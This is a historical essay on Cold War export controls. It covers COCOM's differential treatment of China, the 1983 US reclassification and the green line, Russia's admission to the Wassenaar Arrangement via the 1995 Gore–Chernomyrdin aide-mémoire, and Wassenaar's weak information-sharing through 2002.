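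Hanson's research on the chemical industry supports this argument. Western companies supplied equipment to Soviet chemical plants, but the plants kept relying on imports and did not learn to make their own equipment. Managers at one plant made a British supplier expand the instruction "open valve A" to tell the operator to turn the valve three times anticlockwise with both hands. Soviet agencies also competed with each other for imports. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

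This explains the weakness of Soviet civilian industry better than it explains COCOM's effect on the armed forces. Lind and Mastanduno themselves write that the military sector had the best engineers and equipment and was reasonably good at innovation. The Baltic Shipyard did manage to use its new machines, but it had help from the manufacturers' staff, and Toshiba's contract covered five years of service and spare parts. A factory with a smuggled machine usually had no support from the manufacturer. The controls may therefore have caused some of the Soviet difficulty in using Western technology.

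Marks gives COCOM far more credit, and nearly ranks export controls alongside NATO as the main reason the West won the Cold War. His evidence is that Russia in 1989 looked more like America in the early 1950s than like the modern West. But central planning could have produced the same result without an embargo, and most of what a visitor would have noticed, such as shops, cars and household goods, had little to do with COCOM's lists.

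The National Academies panel made a more modest case in 1987, judging COCOM "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect", mainly because members had tightened their controls since 1980. They had added some machine tools and semiconductor manufacturing equipment to the list, removed simpler computers and brought in military experts to advise them. The panel thought most governments were committed to enforcing the new list against the Soviet bloc, and that the United States could rely on COCOM much more than a few years earlier.

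The Soviet Union's choice to keep its economy largely separate from the West also helped COCOM. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about 10 per cent of COCOM countries' total trade, so governments had fewer shipments to check and most of their companies could obey the rules without losing an important customer.

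## China under COCOM: looser controls without membership

China was a target of COCOM's controls from 1950 until the committee closed. The House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* lists China alongside the Soviet Union and the other Warsaw Pact states. China never joined COCOM, but the members changed their controls on it several times. These were at first stricter than the controls on the Soviet Union, and from 1980 they were looser.

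### The China differential

Lee (1985) writes in *1983 Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* that the United States persuaded COCOM to apply its controls to China in 1950. Two years later, during the Korean War, the members set up a separate China Committee (ChinCom) with much stricter rules. The gap between the two sets of controls became known as the China differential. European members began to loosen the restrictions in the mid-1950s, and in 1957 the members abolished the separate list. ChinCom then had little to do, but it existed on paper until January 1972.

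The United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971. *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (Nimmo 1984) counts some 1,100 items that only the United States restricted and that communist countries could freely buy from other COCOM members. China bought such goods elsewhere, so American firms lost orders and the embargo kept little from China.

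*Computers for China* (Gong 2025), a study based on archives in five countries, describes a second China differential that began in 1969. COCOM's members stopped licensing 42 listed items for China while making the same items easier to sell to the Soviet Union. China had tested its first nuclear bomb five years earlier, and the members wanted to hinder further tests. The earlier accounts by Lee and Nimmo both treat 1957 as the end of COCOM's discrimination against China, and they probably missed the second differential because of COCOM's secrecy.

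The members had disagreed in particular about exporting computers to China. In late 1968 the American delegation argued that "no computers as defined by the Coordinating Committee should be exported there", because they could help China improve its warheads and missiles. Britain wanted to lift controls on computers for civilian work such as population censuses and geological surveys. Japan told the State Department that it would not accept stricter controls on computers for China.

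In March 1972 the State Department concluded that the new restrictions hurt American firms more than others, because American computers, avionics and communications equipment were more advanced and so fell under the embargo more often. By March 1975 the members had ended the special treatment of 41 of the 42 items, leaving only computers.

### Competition for Chinese orders

In 1973 the Chinese government planned to spend $4.3 billion on foreign plants and machines. It also needed computers to process seismic data from its oilfields. COCOM members competed for these orders, but each sale of an embargoed computer still needed an exception from the committee.

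In 1974 the French and Canadian subsidiaries of Control Data, an American computer company, each tried to sell China a Cyber 172 computer for offshore oil exploration. The French subsidiary and its partner won the contract, worth $6.7 million. The United States delayed approval because China refused to allow inspections to check whether its armed forces were using the computer. Eventually the company offered to station a technician at the site for eighteen months, and China agreed, provided that his access to the computer was restricted. The United States withdrew its objection in COCOM in October 1976, and the computer was delivered three years later.

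China had no delegate at COCOM in Paris, but as a customer it could refuse a condition and look for another seller. This gave it some influence over the terms of individual sales but none over COCOM's rules.

Members also used the exception procedure against each other. In July 1978 the United States asked COCOM to let IBM sell a 370/138 computer to a factory in Shenyang. Japan objected that the request should have come from Tokyo, because IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine and its main parts came from outside the United States. West Germany supported Japan. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted one for the same computer, and COCOM approved it.

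Some sellers bypassed COCOM. In 1972 French exporters used a Swiss subsidiary to sell China an optical instrument for tracking missiles. The official trade in embargoed computers was still small. In 1976 France asked COCOM to approve five computer sales to China, worth $1.22 million in total, and Britain asked it to approve one.

### China as a counterweight to Moscow

For most of the 1970s the United States tried to treat China and the Soviet Union alike, partly to protect détente. It began to favour China in 1979. In August Vice President Walter Mondale told Chinese leaders that the United States would ease controls on several advanced technologies, and in October the Defense Department changed its guidelines so that it could approve computers for China that it would refuse to the Soviet Union.

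The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December helped the United States win over its allies. Washington proposed preferential treatment for China in COCOM in March 1980, and Norway and the Netherlands quickly agreed. Japan asked for careful safeguards, while Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that no other target state should benefit. By Gong's account, the members had essentially accepted the new policy by mid-April.

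The strategic reason for looser controls was that China and the Soviet Union had become enemies. In the 1960s the Soviet Union had massed troops on the Chinese border and considered attacking China's nuclear installations. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) calls China a strategic asset, if not an ally, in the competition with Moscow. Selling China technology would strengthen it against the Soviet Union and improve its relations with the United States.

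Opponents thought this short-sighted. Senator Jake Garn, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, asked in 1983 how the United States could be sure that China would not use American technology against it, as he believed the Soviet Union had done. Others worried about Taiwan and Korea, or expected the Soviet Union to respond by building up its own forces. Supporters answered that China was too weak to threaten the United States unless it received the most advanced military systems in large numbers. They also argued that identical restrictions put China at a disadvantage because it was much further behind.

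The strategic argument explains the American policy change better than it explains what the allies did. Britain, France and Japan had wanted looser controls since the 1960s, mainly to help trade. After 1980 they met less resistance from the United States.

In May 1982, after two years of negotiation, Japan and the United States agreed to approve the sale to China of two large computers, a Hitachi M-180 and an IBM 3033. Both were powerful enough to help with nuclear development, which COCOM members had tried to hinder with special restrictions in 1969. The United States also began to allow some arms sales. In 1986 it approved the sale of 55 sets of avionics for China's F-8 fighters.

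### The American reclassification of 1983

The US government grouped countries by how strictly it controlled exports to them. For two decades China was in the most restricted group. After the embargo ended, the government moved China into the Soviet bloc's group, and in April 1980 it gave China a group of its own. In November 1983 the Reagan administration moved China into a group with the NATO allies, Japan and India, but China was the only country in that group whose purchases remained subject to national security controls and COCOM review.

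Two years earlier the administration had promised China technology twice as advanced as it had allowed the Soviet Union before the invasion of Afghanistan. Officials had no clear way to apply this standard, and even sales below it went through long reviews. The 1983 rules replaced it with three zones:

| Zone | Goods | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Minimal security risk | The Commerce Department could approve the sale alone |
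| Intermediate | Very advanced technology | Other agencies reviewed each case, with a presumption of approval |
| Red | Technology with direct uses in advanced military systems | Strong presumption of refusal |

Officials expected three-quarters of applications to fall in the green zone. In the first quarter of 1984 the Commerce Department approved 1,163 applications to export technology to China, worth $315 million, according to Lee. A year earlier it had approved 555, worth $61 million.

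The Office of Technology Assessment puts the value of all approved licences for China at $374 million in 1980 and $5.5 billion in 1985. These figures exaggerate the growth in sales. Total American exports to China were only $3.9 billion in 1985, so many licences must have gone unused. Several firms might obtain licences for the same sale, and some buyers lost interest while they waited.

The United States could change its own rules, but it still had to submit many sales to COCOM for review. The committee considered 825 American requests to export to China in 1983, and officials expected to send it 3,500 in 1984. Firms in other member countries complained that the United States had loosened its policy before COCOM did, which gave American exporters an advantage.

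### How a green-line sale worked

In late 1985 COCOM's members agreed that each government could approve certain listed goods for China on its own and only had to notify the committee. The goods had to fall below set performance levels, which became known as the "green line". Sales of more advanced goods still needed COCOM's approval. In early 1986 the American green zone, which had originally covered seven categories of goods, grew to 27, including lasers, robots and machines for making computer chips.

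Around 1985, a computer that processed 48 megabits of data per second or more needed a general exception before it could be sold to a communist buyer, according to the press report *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*. This exception required the consent of every other COCOM member. A mainframe that processed 100 megabits per second, for example, would have needed one.

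The American green zone for China went up to 155 megabits in 1983. The Commerce Department could therefore approve a 100-megabit machine without consulting other American agencies, but COCOM still had to review the sale. The 1985 agreement removed the COCOM review for goods below COCOM's own green line. The members had set out to expand the green zone, so the machine probably qualified. If it did, a French firm could sell it to China with only a French government licence. The other members would learn of the sale but could not veto it.

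American requests to COCOM for sales to China fell from 237 in January 1986 to 64 in August. Reviews of more advanced goods did not get much faster. In December 1986, American applications to export to China that needed review by other agencies or COCOM took more than 200 days on average.

About $56 billion of the roughly $80 billion in American foreign sales subject to export controls in 1985 involved technology below the green line, according to an estimate in the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Export Policy and National Security*.

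### What changed after June 1989

In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment considered whether COCOM should stop reviewing sales to China altogether. Ending the reviews would have shown that the West fully accepted China as a trading partner, but if China later became hostile, the members might not agree to bring them back. COCOM continued to review sales to China.

On 4 June 1989 Chinese troops killed large numbers of protesters in Beijing. The next day President George H. W. Bush suspended American arms sales to China, which affected the fighter avionics. The European Community announced an arms embargo later that month. In February 1990 an American law required the president to seek COCOM's agreement not to loosen controls on China further, including by raising the performance levels of the green line.

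The members kept the green line, and China still benefited from it in 1992, according to a brief by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO Hong Kong Department, 1992). By then COCOM had replaced its industrial list with a shorter "core list". The change reduced China's advantage over other target states, but some of the new limits were looser than the green line, and the members generally let China benefit from them too.

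The United States now wanted to end China's preferential treatment by giving the former Soviet republics better terms. China would have kept its existing access but lost its advantage over them. The British officials thought the American motive was political rather than strategic, and expected the United States to justify the proposal by pointing to China's record on the spread of weapons. They also had to consider Hong Kong, which Britain was due to return to China in 1997. As that date approached, other members were likely to treat exports to Hong Kong like exports to China. Looser controls on China would make this less of a problem. Even so, the officials advised Britain not to insist if no other member supported it.

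Because China was not a member of COCOM, the members could loosen controls on exports to China, suspend arms sales or favour its rivals without its consent. But they needed each other's consent to change COCOM's common rules, and several of them profited from sales to China. This may help explain why the green line survived 1989, while arms sales, which each government could stop by itself, ended within days or weeks. Keeping China outside also had a drawback for the members, because China had never agreed to follow their rules for its own exports. As a member, it would have had to follow those rules, but it could also have vetoed the 1992 proposal.

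## How Russia was admitted to the Wassenaar Arrangement, 1992–1996

Russia, unlike China, went from COCOM's main target in 1989 to a founding member of its successor in 1996. Nobody planned this from the start. The members first shortened their lists of controlled goods, then offered to make purchases easier for Russia if it improved its export controls, and only later decided to close COCOM and bring Russia into a new group.

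### Shorter lists and a Cooperation Forum

After communist governments fell across eastern Europe in 1989, COCOM's members were restricting sales to countries they had promised economic aid. In January 1990 they began a review at President George H. W. Bush's request. That June they removed thirty entries from the industrial list and agreed to draw up a shorter core list, according to the National Academies. They adopted the new system in Paris on 23 May 1991, according to a White House statement in Public Papers of the Presidents (1991).

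The National Academies wanted COCOM to go further and normally approve civilian sales to the Soviet Union if the buyer accepted checks, including some unannounced visits. They also warned that suppliers outside COCOM would not keep submitting valuable exports to a committee in which they had no vote, and suggested making those countries members or observers.

Soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Raanan proposed that COCOM use its methods against governments like Iraq's. Lipson writes that what Western governments learned about Iraq's weapons programmes during the 1991 Gulf War persuaded them that they still needed common export controls, though for a different purpose.

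On 1 June 1992 COCOM's members decided to invite target states that had begun political reforms to an informal Cooperation Forum. The United States had proposed the idea, as a British minister explained in Hansard's *High Technology Exports*. The Forum first met in Paris on 23 and 24 November (Hansard, 1992), and 42 countries took part (NTI, *Wassenaar Arrangement*).

The members used the Forum to offer reforming countries a gradual increase in what COCOM would let them buy if they set up effective export controls. Britain wanted to begin with modest changes in procedure and consider taking a country off the list of targets later, if the country also made progress on democracy and arms control, according to Nonproarchive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), an archive's description of a British government file. A US–Russian statement in Public Papers of the Presidents (1992) endorsed the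 Forum as a way to help Russia build controls comparable to COCOM's and to ensure that buyers used sensitive goods for civilian purposes.

In the National Academies' *Joint Statement of the Delegations of the RAS and NAS*, the American and Russian academies of sciences already thought that COCOM could ideally admit Russia itself, once the two sides trusted each other as much as the NATO countries and Japan did.

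### Closing COCOM without a successor

In April 1993 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin met in Vancouver and agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology. Accounts differ over who decided to close COCOM. The American delegation to Wassenaar traced the decision to the summit, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded the closure. According to most of the accounts Lipson collected, American officials first tried to save COCOM by loosening its controls further. They gave up because the members were divided and because Yeltsin and Georgia's leader, Eduard Shevardnadze, were pressing for change.

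Both versions may be partly right, since the allies could have wanted COCOM gone while the United States chose what would replace it. Lynn Davis, the State Department official in charge of the American negotiations, testified that Washington proposed to its allies in mid-1993 that a broader arrangement succeed COCOM. The administration believed that the embargo was holding back Russia's market reforms and the conversion of its arms factories to civilian work.

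On 16 November 1993, in The Hague, the seventeen members agreed to close COCOM and create a body temporarily called the New Forum. A Norwegian diplomat chaired a working group on its rules, which first met on 6 December in COCOM's Paris offices, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 36-37 from FCO 177-1303* (2023). German officials led the work on the control lists, and Frans Engering of the Netherlands led the overall negotiations.

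The members had hoped to have the new group ready when COCOM closed on 31 March 1994, but it was not. On the last day, COCOM's staff reportedly still did not know whether they would have a role in whatever followed. The members agreed to keep using the COCOM lists in their national controls. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own chronology, six countries that had cooperated with COCOM from outside now joined the talks as full participants: Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. The period that followed, which some people called "NoCom", lasted more than two years, mainly because the 23 governments could not agree about Russia.

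### The deadlock over Iran

Russia had said in January 1994 that it wanted to join. That spring, American officials said they would oppose its membership as long as it sold weapons to Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September the participants agreed on membership criteria, which included "responsible" export policies towards Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Russia's sales to Iran therefore conflicted with a condition the group had set before admitting it.

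Yeltsin offered a concession at a summit in Washington the same month. He promised that once Russia had fulfilled its existing contracts, there would be "no new contracts, no new supplies, no new shipments of weapons" to Iran, as The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Promise on Iran Stirs Trouble at Home* reported. This exempted a large volume of arms, because the existing contracts covered Kilo-class submarines, T-72 tanks and fighter aircraft. Yeltsin had not publicly listed the remaining deliveries or given a date for the last one.

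In October Engering still expected to finish by the end of the year. But when the participants met in the Dutch town of Wassenaar on 21 and 22 December, the United States reportedly pressed them to start without Russia. The European governments refused because they thought a group without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate. They and Japan cared less about Iran and were prepared to admit Russia first and settle the question of the sales later.

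The Russian official Pyotr Litavrin later wrote that the United States and Canada, with some British sympathy, had delayed Russia's admission to win political concessions. He acknowledged that they also wanted a more efficient Russian export control system. In the end, though, the main issue was Iran, and the governments seem to have devoted much less effort to how well Russia could police its own exporters.

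In March 1995 the European Union's foreign ministers suggested inviting Russia into the talks. At a summit in Moscow in May, Clinton announced progress on weapons sales that would "permit Russia to be a founding member" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1995). He and Boris Yeltsin left the details to Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin. *No Agreement Yet on Bringing Russia into Post-COCOM Regime* (Odessey, 1995) reports that a week before Gore and Chernomyrdin met, a senior American official still did not know whether the wording was final.

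### The bargain of June 1995

Gore and Chernomyrdin signed an aide-mémoire, a written record of an understanding, on 30 June 1995. The US government classified it, and most of the related records are still closed, according to the Clinton Library's *Russian American Aide Memoire*. Newspapers printed parts of the text in October 2000. Senator Joseph Biden then read several passages aloud at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *A Review of Gore-Chernomyrdin Diplomacy* (2001).

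Russia promised to sign no new contracts to supply Iran with weapons or the technology for making them. It attached a list of the deliveries it still intended to make, which it accepted as "the totality of the existing obligations". It could not change the old contracts to send more weapons or different ones, and it had to end all deliveries by 31 December 1999. The list reportedly included tanks, armoured vehicles, torpedoes, bombs and one submarine, the last of three that Iran had ordered in 1988.

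In return, the United States supported Russia as a founding member of the new group. It also gave Russia details of its own arms sales to Saudi Arabia. It was prepared to take "appropriate steps to avoid any penalties" under American law for the deliveries on the list, as long as Russia kept its promises and the list was complete.

American politicians later argued about the last of these terms. A 1992 law, which Gore had co-sponsored as a senator, required sanctions on countries that supplied Iran with destabilising numbers and types of advanced weapons. Clinton administration officials told the Senate that they had checked Russia's list before Gore signed and found nothing on it that would trigger sanctions. But in January 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had written to her Russian counterpart that, without the aide-mémoire, the sales would have been subject to sanctions. The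 officials said her letter was a stern warning that left out the finer points of the law.

If the officials were right, the United States gave up almost nothing by making the promise about penalties, and membership was the main thing Russia received. John Barker, one of those officials, described the exchange this way. He testified that Washington had little direct leverage and was asking Russia to give up billions of dollars in arms sales to join a group that would restrict its sales further. If Albright's letter was accurate, Russia also received protection from sanctions, and membership alone was not enough to persuade it.

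### What became of the promise

Russia partly kept the agreement. It signed arms deals with Iran worth about $200 million between 1996 and 1999, according to a study for Congress cited in Arms Control Today's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal*. The deals from 1987 to 1990 were worth $2.5 billion, according to figures Biden gave the Senate. The defence analyst Anthony Cordesman considered the violations minor. He attributed the fall in sales partly to American pressure and partly to Iran's lack of money, so the aide-mémoire explains only part of the fall.

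In 1999 Russia told the United States that it would miss the December deadline and asked for more time. Washington objected, but the deliveries continued. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Agreements over Iran in Spotlight* (2000) reports that Albright asked in her January letter what Russia had delivered and what it still had to ship. Early that year Iran also began to receive five military transport helicopters that were reportedly not on the 1995 list.

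*The New York Times* reported the agreement on 13 October 2000, less than a month before Gore stood for president. In early November Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, told the United States that Russia would withdraw from the agreement on 1 December. He blamed the publicity, because both sides had agreed to keep the text confidential. *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese 2000) reports that an American official called this a "pretext" and said Russia simply wanted to be free to sell arms to Iran. Russia had decided months before the story broke to continue deliveries after the deadline, which supports the American view.

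The United States threatened sanctions if Russia signed new contracts. It could no longer offer membership as an incentive, because Russia had been a member since 1995. The group's rules did not replace the promise either. They let each member decide its own exports, so a Russian sale of tanks to Iran would have required at most a report to the other members.

### The failed plenary and the July settlement

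The June agreement made Russia's admission possible. The participants admitted it on 11–12 September 1995, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, which brought their number to 28. On 19 December they agreed to establish the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the Arrangement's own chronology; the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* gives 18 December, and NTI gives both 9 and 19 December.

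The 28 governments had agreed on a framework but not on all the rules. The six largest arms suppliers among them (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia) met separately to discuss how much to tell each other about arms sales. The French and Russian delegations resisted American conditions. Countries outside these meetings, such as Japan, Norway and the Netherlands, urged the six to reach agreement.

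The first plenary opened in Vienna on 2 April 1996 and broke down the next day. The delegates quarrelled over when a member should report undercutting, which means licensing a sale that another member has refused. Most wanted the member to report it when issuing the licence, but Russia wanted to report it only after completing the sale. If a machine takes a year to build, a report at the licensing stage gives other governments months to try to stop the delivery, while a report after the sale comes too late for them to act.

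Russia also had a commercial interest in the denial notices, since each one identified a buyer who had just lost a supplier. Lelyveld later reported that Moscow had insisted on using other members' notices to find customers. Many Russians suspected the United States of using export controls to take over Russian arms markets.

The United States refused to set up the secretariat until Russia gave way. "We were not able to accept a sham of an organization," one Western delegate told *The New York Times*. France and Germany were also obstacles in Vienna, because they opposed naming Iran and Iraq as targets. Engering stepped down in frustration, and Staffan Sohlman of Sweden replaced him.

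When the plenary resumed on 11 July, many participants feared that another failure would end the project. Russia accepted the April text, so the 60-day limit for reporting an undercut runs from the date the licence is approved. Bulgaria and Ukraine took part for the first time. Together with Argentina, Romania and South Korea, which had joined in April, they brought the group to 33 founding members. The members still could not choose between an American and a German candidate to head the secretariat.

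### The founding text

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements*, which the plenary approved that July, gave the group a different purpose from COCOM's. Members undertook to use their national policies to promote "transparency and greater responsibility" in sales of arms and dual-use goods, and so to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of them. The text also protects ordinary civilian trade and every state's right to acquire weapons for self-defence.

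The members agreed to cooperate more closely if a region's situation or a state's behaviour became "a cause for serious concern". This clause lets them treat a country as dangerous for a time without permanently listing it as a target. But deciding that a country has become a concern is difficult because it requires consensus.

The duty to report undercutting covers only the sensitive part of the dual-use list, and it ends three years after the original refusal. Members also report arms deliveries to non-members twice a year, in seven categories including tanks, warships and missiles. The United States wanted to include ground-to-air missiles, but other countries resisted.

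The text does not name Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea, although the participants had agreed in 1994 to judge applicants by their policies towards these four countries. Davis said in January 1996 that all the participants had national policies against arms exports to the four. Russia was then still delivering weapons to Iran under old contracts, so the group was interpreting its own criterion generously. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the criteria depended mostly on what members said about themselves, and that Russia's export control system was hard for outsiders to examine.

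### Who wanted the looser rules

The record of the negotiations supports blaming Russia's admission for Wassenaar's weakness, as critics sometimes do, in only one of the main disputes, and Russia lost that dispute.

| Proposed rule | Main supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No export veto | COCOM's own members | Agreed in November 1993, before Russia joined the talks |
| No named targets | Most participants, including France and Germany | Adopted |
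| No advance notice of arms sales | Every participant except the United States | Adopted |
| Reports on only seven categories of arms | France and Britain | Adopted |
| Notice of undercutting only after the sale | Russia | Rejected in July 1996 |

Russia entered the talks less than six months before the participants were due to finish, and Lipson writes that this limited its role. By then COCOM's members had adopted national discretion, and the participants had declared in December 1994 that the new group would be open to any state that met its criteria. According to the Congressional Research Service, no participant seemed to want controls as strong as COCOM's or as much American dominance. Even without Russia, the group would probably have had no export veto and no named targets.

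Russia may nevertheless have influenced the rules before it joined, because the other members expected it to join. They could hardly invite Russia into a group that named it as a target. The United States would also have found an export veto far less attractive, since Russia could have used it to block American sales. Lipson adds that a veto would have been less practical in a larger group, because seventeen governments had already found it hard to agree on each sale and thirty or forty would have found it harder.

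The talks were private, so these accounts come largely from journalists and American officials. They may make the United States look stricter and more isolated than it was. But they hardly favour France, Germany or Britain, so they are unlikely to exaggerate Russia's innocence.

### Why the members chose a broad group

In *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis attributes the Wassenaar Arrangement's "big tent" membership to the politics of the time. Lewis, who writes from experience of such negotiations, says that NATO was preparing to expand and that Western governments wanted to involve Russia and the former Warsaw Pact countries in security matters. They therefore invited countries that did not make the full range of controlled technologies.

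Lewis also writes that side deals made the group attractive. He does not describe them, since senior officials negotiated some in private, but he suggests a parallel with American–Russian cooperation in space, which gave Russia income and kept its engineers from working for Iran or China. To build support, the United States let Dutch, Norwegian and German officials chair the talks, although everyone knew the project was American. He admits that the Europeans hoped to shrink controls after the Cold War, while the United States hoped to preserve them.

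Lipson uses the same events to test three theories of why states cooperate. One of them, realism, holds that states cooperate to counter a common threat or because a dominant state makes them. This fits COCOM well and explains why it closed, but not why 33 states then built another group without agreeing on a common threat. The United States could not simply have imposed the new group either, since it got much less than it wanted.

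Another theory, neoliberalism, treats the group as a bargain between states with overlapping interests. Membership offered the prospect of better access to Western technology, and a South Korean official expected it to help his country trade in supercomputers. But the members disagreed about what problem they were solving. The United States thought each member would be tempted to cheat for profit, so the group needed monitoring and enforcement. The Europeans thought members mainly needed to align their policies, and that penalties would do more harm than good.

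The third theory, constructivism, emphasises norms, or shared ideas of how a respectable state behaves. On this view, governments joined such groups partly because belonging to them had become part of being a normal member of the international community. Lipson cites research that attributes Russia's early cooperation to its leaders' wish to belong to the West. Yeltsin said at Vancouver that Russia and the United States could cooperate because they were now "democratic partners".

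Lipson concludes that all three theories explain part of the outcome, but that norms mattered more than security analysts usually expect. Norms help explain why European governments thought a group without Russia would lack legitimacy. They explain Russia's own conduct less well, since it looks much more like bargaining. Russia gave up future sales to Iran in exchange for specific benefits, fought in Vienna for a rule that suited its arms exporters, and left the Iran agreement four years after the group began work.

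The disagreement affects when a state should be admitted. If working with other members gradually changes a government's habits, it can make sense to admit states with poor export records, and Lipson recommends considering this. He cites other scholars who wanted to engage China early for the same reason. If states mainly bargain, existing members should obtain what they want before admission, in a form the new member cannot easily abandon.

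China never reached the point of negotiating its admission. In early 1994 Engering reportedly had a mandate to open talks with China later, and Japan hoped that it might become a founding member, but American officials never expected this. They later told Congress that China had not been invited because it exported arms to Iran and Pakistan and fell short of other criteria. Russia had also been selling arms to Iran, but the European governments had refused to start the group without Russia, and no member took that position on China.

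## The Wassenaar Arrangement in practice, 1996–2021

Wassenaar's members first exchanged information in September 1996. Each state decided its own exports, so the group could influence what its members sold only through exchanges of information and views, as GAO pointed out in an April 2002 review of chipmaking exports to China. The arrangement's success depended on what members told each other and whether they acted on it.

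### What members told each other

In the first exchange, 30 of the 33 members reported their arms deliveries, but only half reported on dual-use goods, according to the Arms Control Association's *Wassenaar Members Review Data Exchange*. American officials said that participation had improved greatly by the second exchange, in March 1997. But at the end of 1998, an American official said that a few countries had consistently stayed out of the dual-use exchange, according to the Association's *Little Progress at Wassenaar Export Control Regime Plenary*.

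The rules left gaps even when members followed them. A member had to report selling night-vision equipment on the dual-use list to a civilian buyer, but not selling similar equipment on the munitions list to an army. Japan and Switzerland, which mainly exported dual-use goods, tried to correct this in 1997. They failed because some members refused new reporting duties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Still Impede Wassenaar Export Control Regime at Plenary*.

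In October 2002 GAO found that members sent their denial notices on schedule only about 36 per cent of the time. Wassenaar's secretariat objected that nobody could calculate a valid figure until it had entered all the notices in a new database. American officials also told GAO that the reports of approved sales were too general to be useful. These reports came twice a year and gave only totals, which did not show who had received the goods or whether one member had sold what another had refused.

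Across the four clubs, three countries had sent 66 per cent of the 951 denial notices. In each club, between 45 and 65 per cent of the members had never sent one. Some of these members may have had no doubtful sales to refuse, but others lacked the means to do so. Argentina joined Wassenaar in 1996 but had no export controls on dual-use goods until June 2000.

### Attempts to tighten the rules

The United States spent the first years trying to get members to report more. France and Russia wanted the group to continue only to exchange information. Both had added a note to the founding text describing the dual-use list as a "reference list" to help governments select goods, which suggests they saw it as less binding than others did. In 1998 the United States proposed ten more categories of arms for reporting, including transport helicopters and ground-to-air missiles. France and Russia blocked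 the proposal, and France argued that the group should first improve the reports it already had.

The members reviewed the whole arrangement in 1999. The United States proposed that they report individual sales instead of totals, cover every listed item and give much more notice before exports. It also wanted a rule against selling goods that another member had refused to sell. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked these proposals. The British government told Parliament that a "small minority" had also prevented reporting on small arms, small warships and short-range missiles (Hansard, 2000). John Holum, the State Department adviser who led the American delegation, publicly listed Wassenaar among the disappointments of 1999 (Arms Control Association, *Wassenaar Members Remain Divided on Arrangement's Scope*).

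Members agreed more easily about weapons that terrorists might use against any of them. In 2000 they adopted common criteria for exporting shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and they later agreed on guidelines for small arms and for laws on arms brokers.

Smith and Udis (2001), in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control*, use game theory to explain why states resist such rules. A state that makes a doubtful sale gets the money at once, while the harm to security comes later and falls on everyone. Each state therefore wants the others to hold back, but is tempted to sell if they are unlikely to find out. Fuller reports would make such sales easier to detect. Smith and Udis add that a state may even join a group to slow it down by veto, and that Wassenaar's lack of progress had raised this suspicion about some members.

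In *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, Beck (2000) argued that Russia and many eastern European states joined the clubs for trade benefits rather than out of concern about the spread of weapons. He thought Ukraine would do less harm if it followed a club's rules from outside, where it could not block decisions. He suggested that if France and Russia kept obstructing Wassenaar, the other members might start a new group without them. That would have removed two opponents of fuller reporting, but the remaining members would still have disagreed about China.

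### A market or a threat

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, described this disagreement at a Senate hearing on 12 April 2000 (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls*, 2000). He said that Wassenaar's most advanced economies saw China as "an important market, not a threat". Japan, the Netherlands and Germany had told Washington they would sell China chipmaking equipment even if the United States refused to. When China wanted a modern chip factory under a programme called Project 909, Japan approved a joint venture with the most advanced equipment while the United States was still debating whether to let its own companies apply for a licence.

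Reinsch also said that in recent years the United States had approved two sales of five-axis machine tools to China, while other members had approved more than twenty. An industry column, American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*, claims that in the mid to late 1990s Washington refused nearly half the applications to sell machine tools to China, while European governments approved almost all of theirs.

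Both sources had reasons to stress how little strict American controls achieved. The column gives the view of machine-tool makers, and the Commerce Department promotes exports as well as controlling them. But GAO reached a similar conclusion about chipmaking equipment in a study for Senator Fred Thompson, who had chaired the hearing and thought American controls had become too loose.

Thompson asked the witnesses whether Wassenaar was keeping dangerous goods out of the wrong hands. Holum answered that the United States achieved most on dual-use goods by approaching governments individually. American officials looked through intelligence for worrying shipments and asked the exporting country to stop them. He thought Wassenaar made these requests more effective because the other government had already made a general commitment to control such goods. Thompson suggested that Wassenaar might instead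 make a government more willing to sell, once it saw that others had reported similar sales without consequences. Holum said he could not discuss some of the evidence in public, so the hearing did not settle the question.

Both officials wanted China to join eventually but agreed that it did not yet qualify. Holum said that having China under the same constraints as the members would serve American interests. He also preferred to have Russia inside because it had many of the technologies the United States wanted to control. He admitted, however, that Russia's membership made consensus harder.

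### Chipmaking equipment for China

In its April 2002 review, GAO measured China's progress by the size of the smallest features its factories could make on a chip. Smaller features allow more powerful chips.

| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

China had cut the gap in chipmaking from between seven and ten years to two or less, largely with foreign help. Of its eight newest major chip factories, five were joint ventures and three relied entirely on foreign capital. GAO found that Wassenaar had not affected China's ability to buy chipmaking equipment, because the United States was the only member concerned about these purchases. Members shared no information about exports of 97 per cent of the electronics items on the list.

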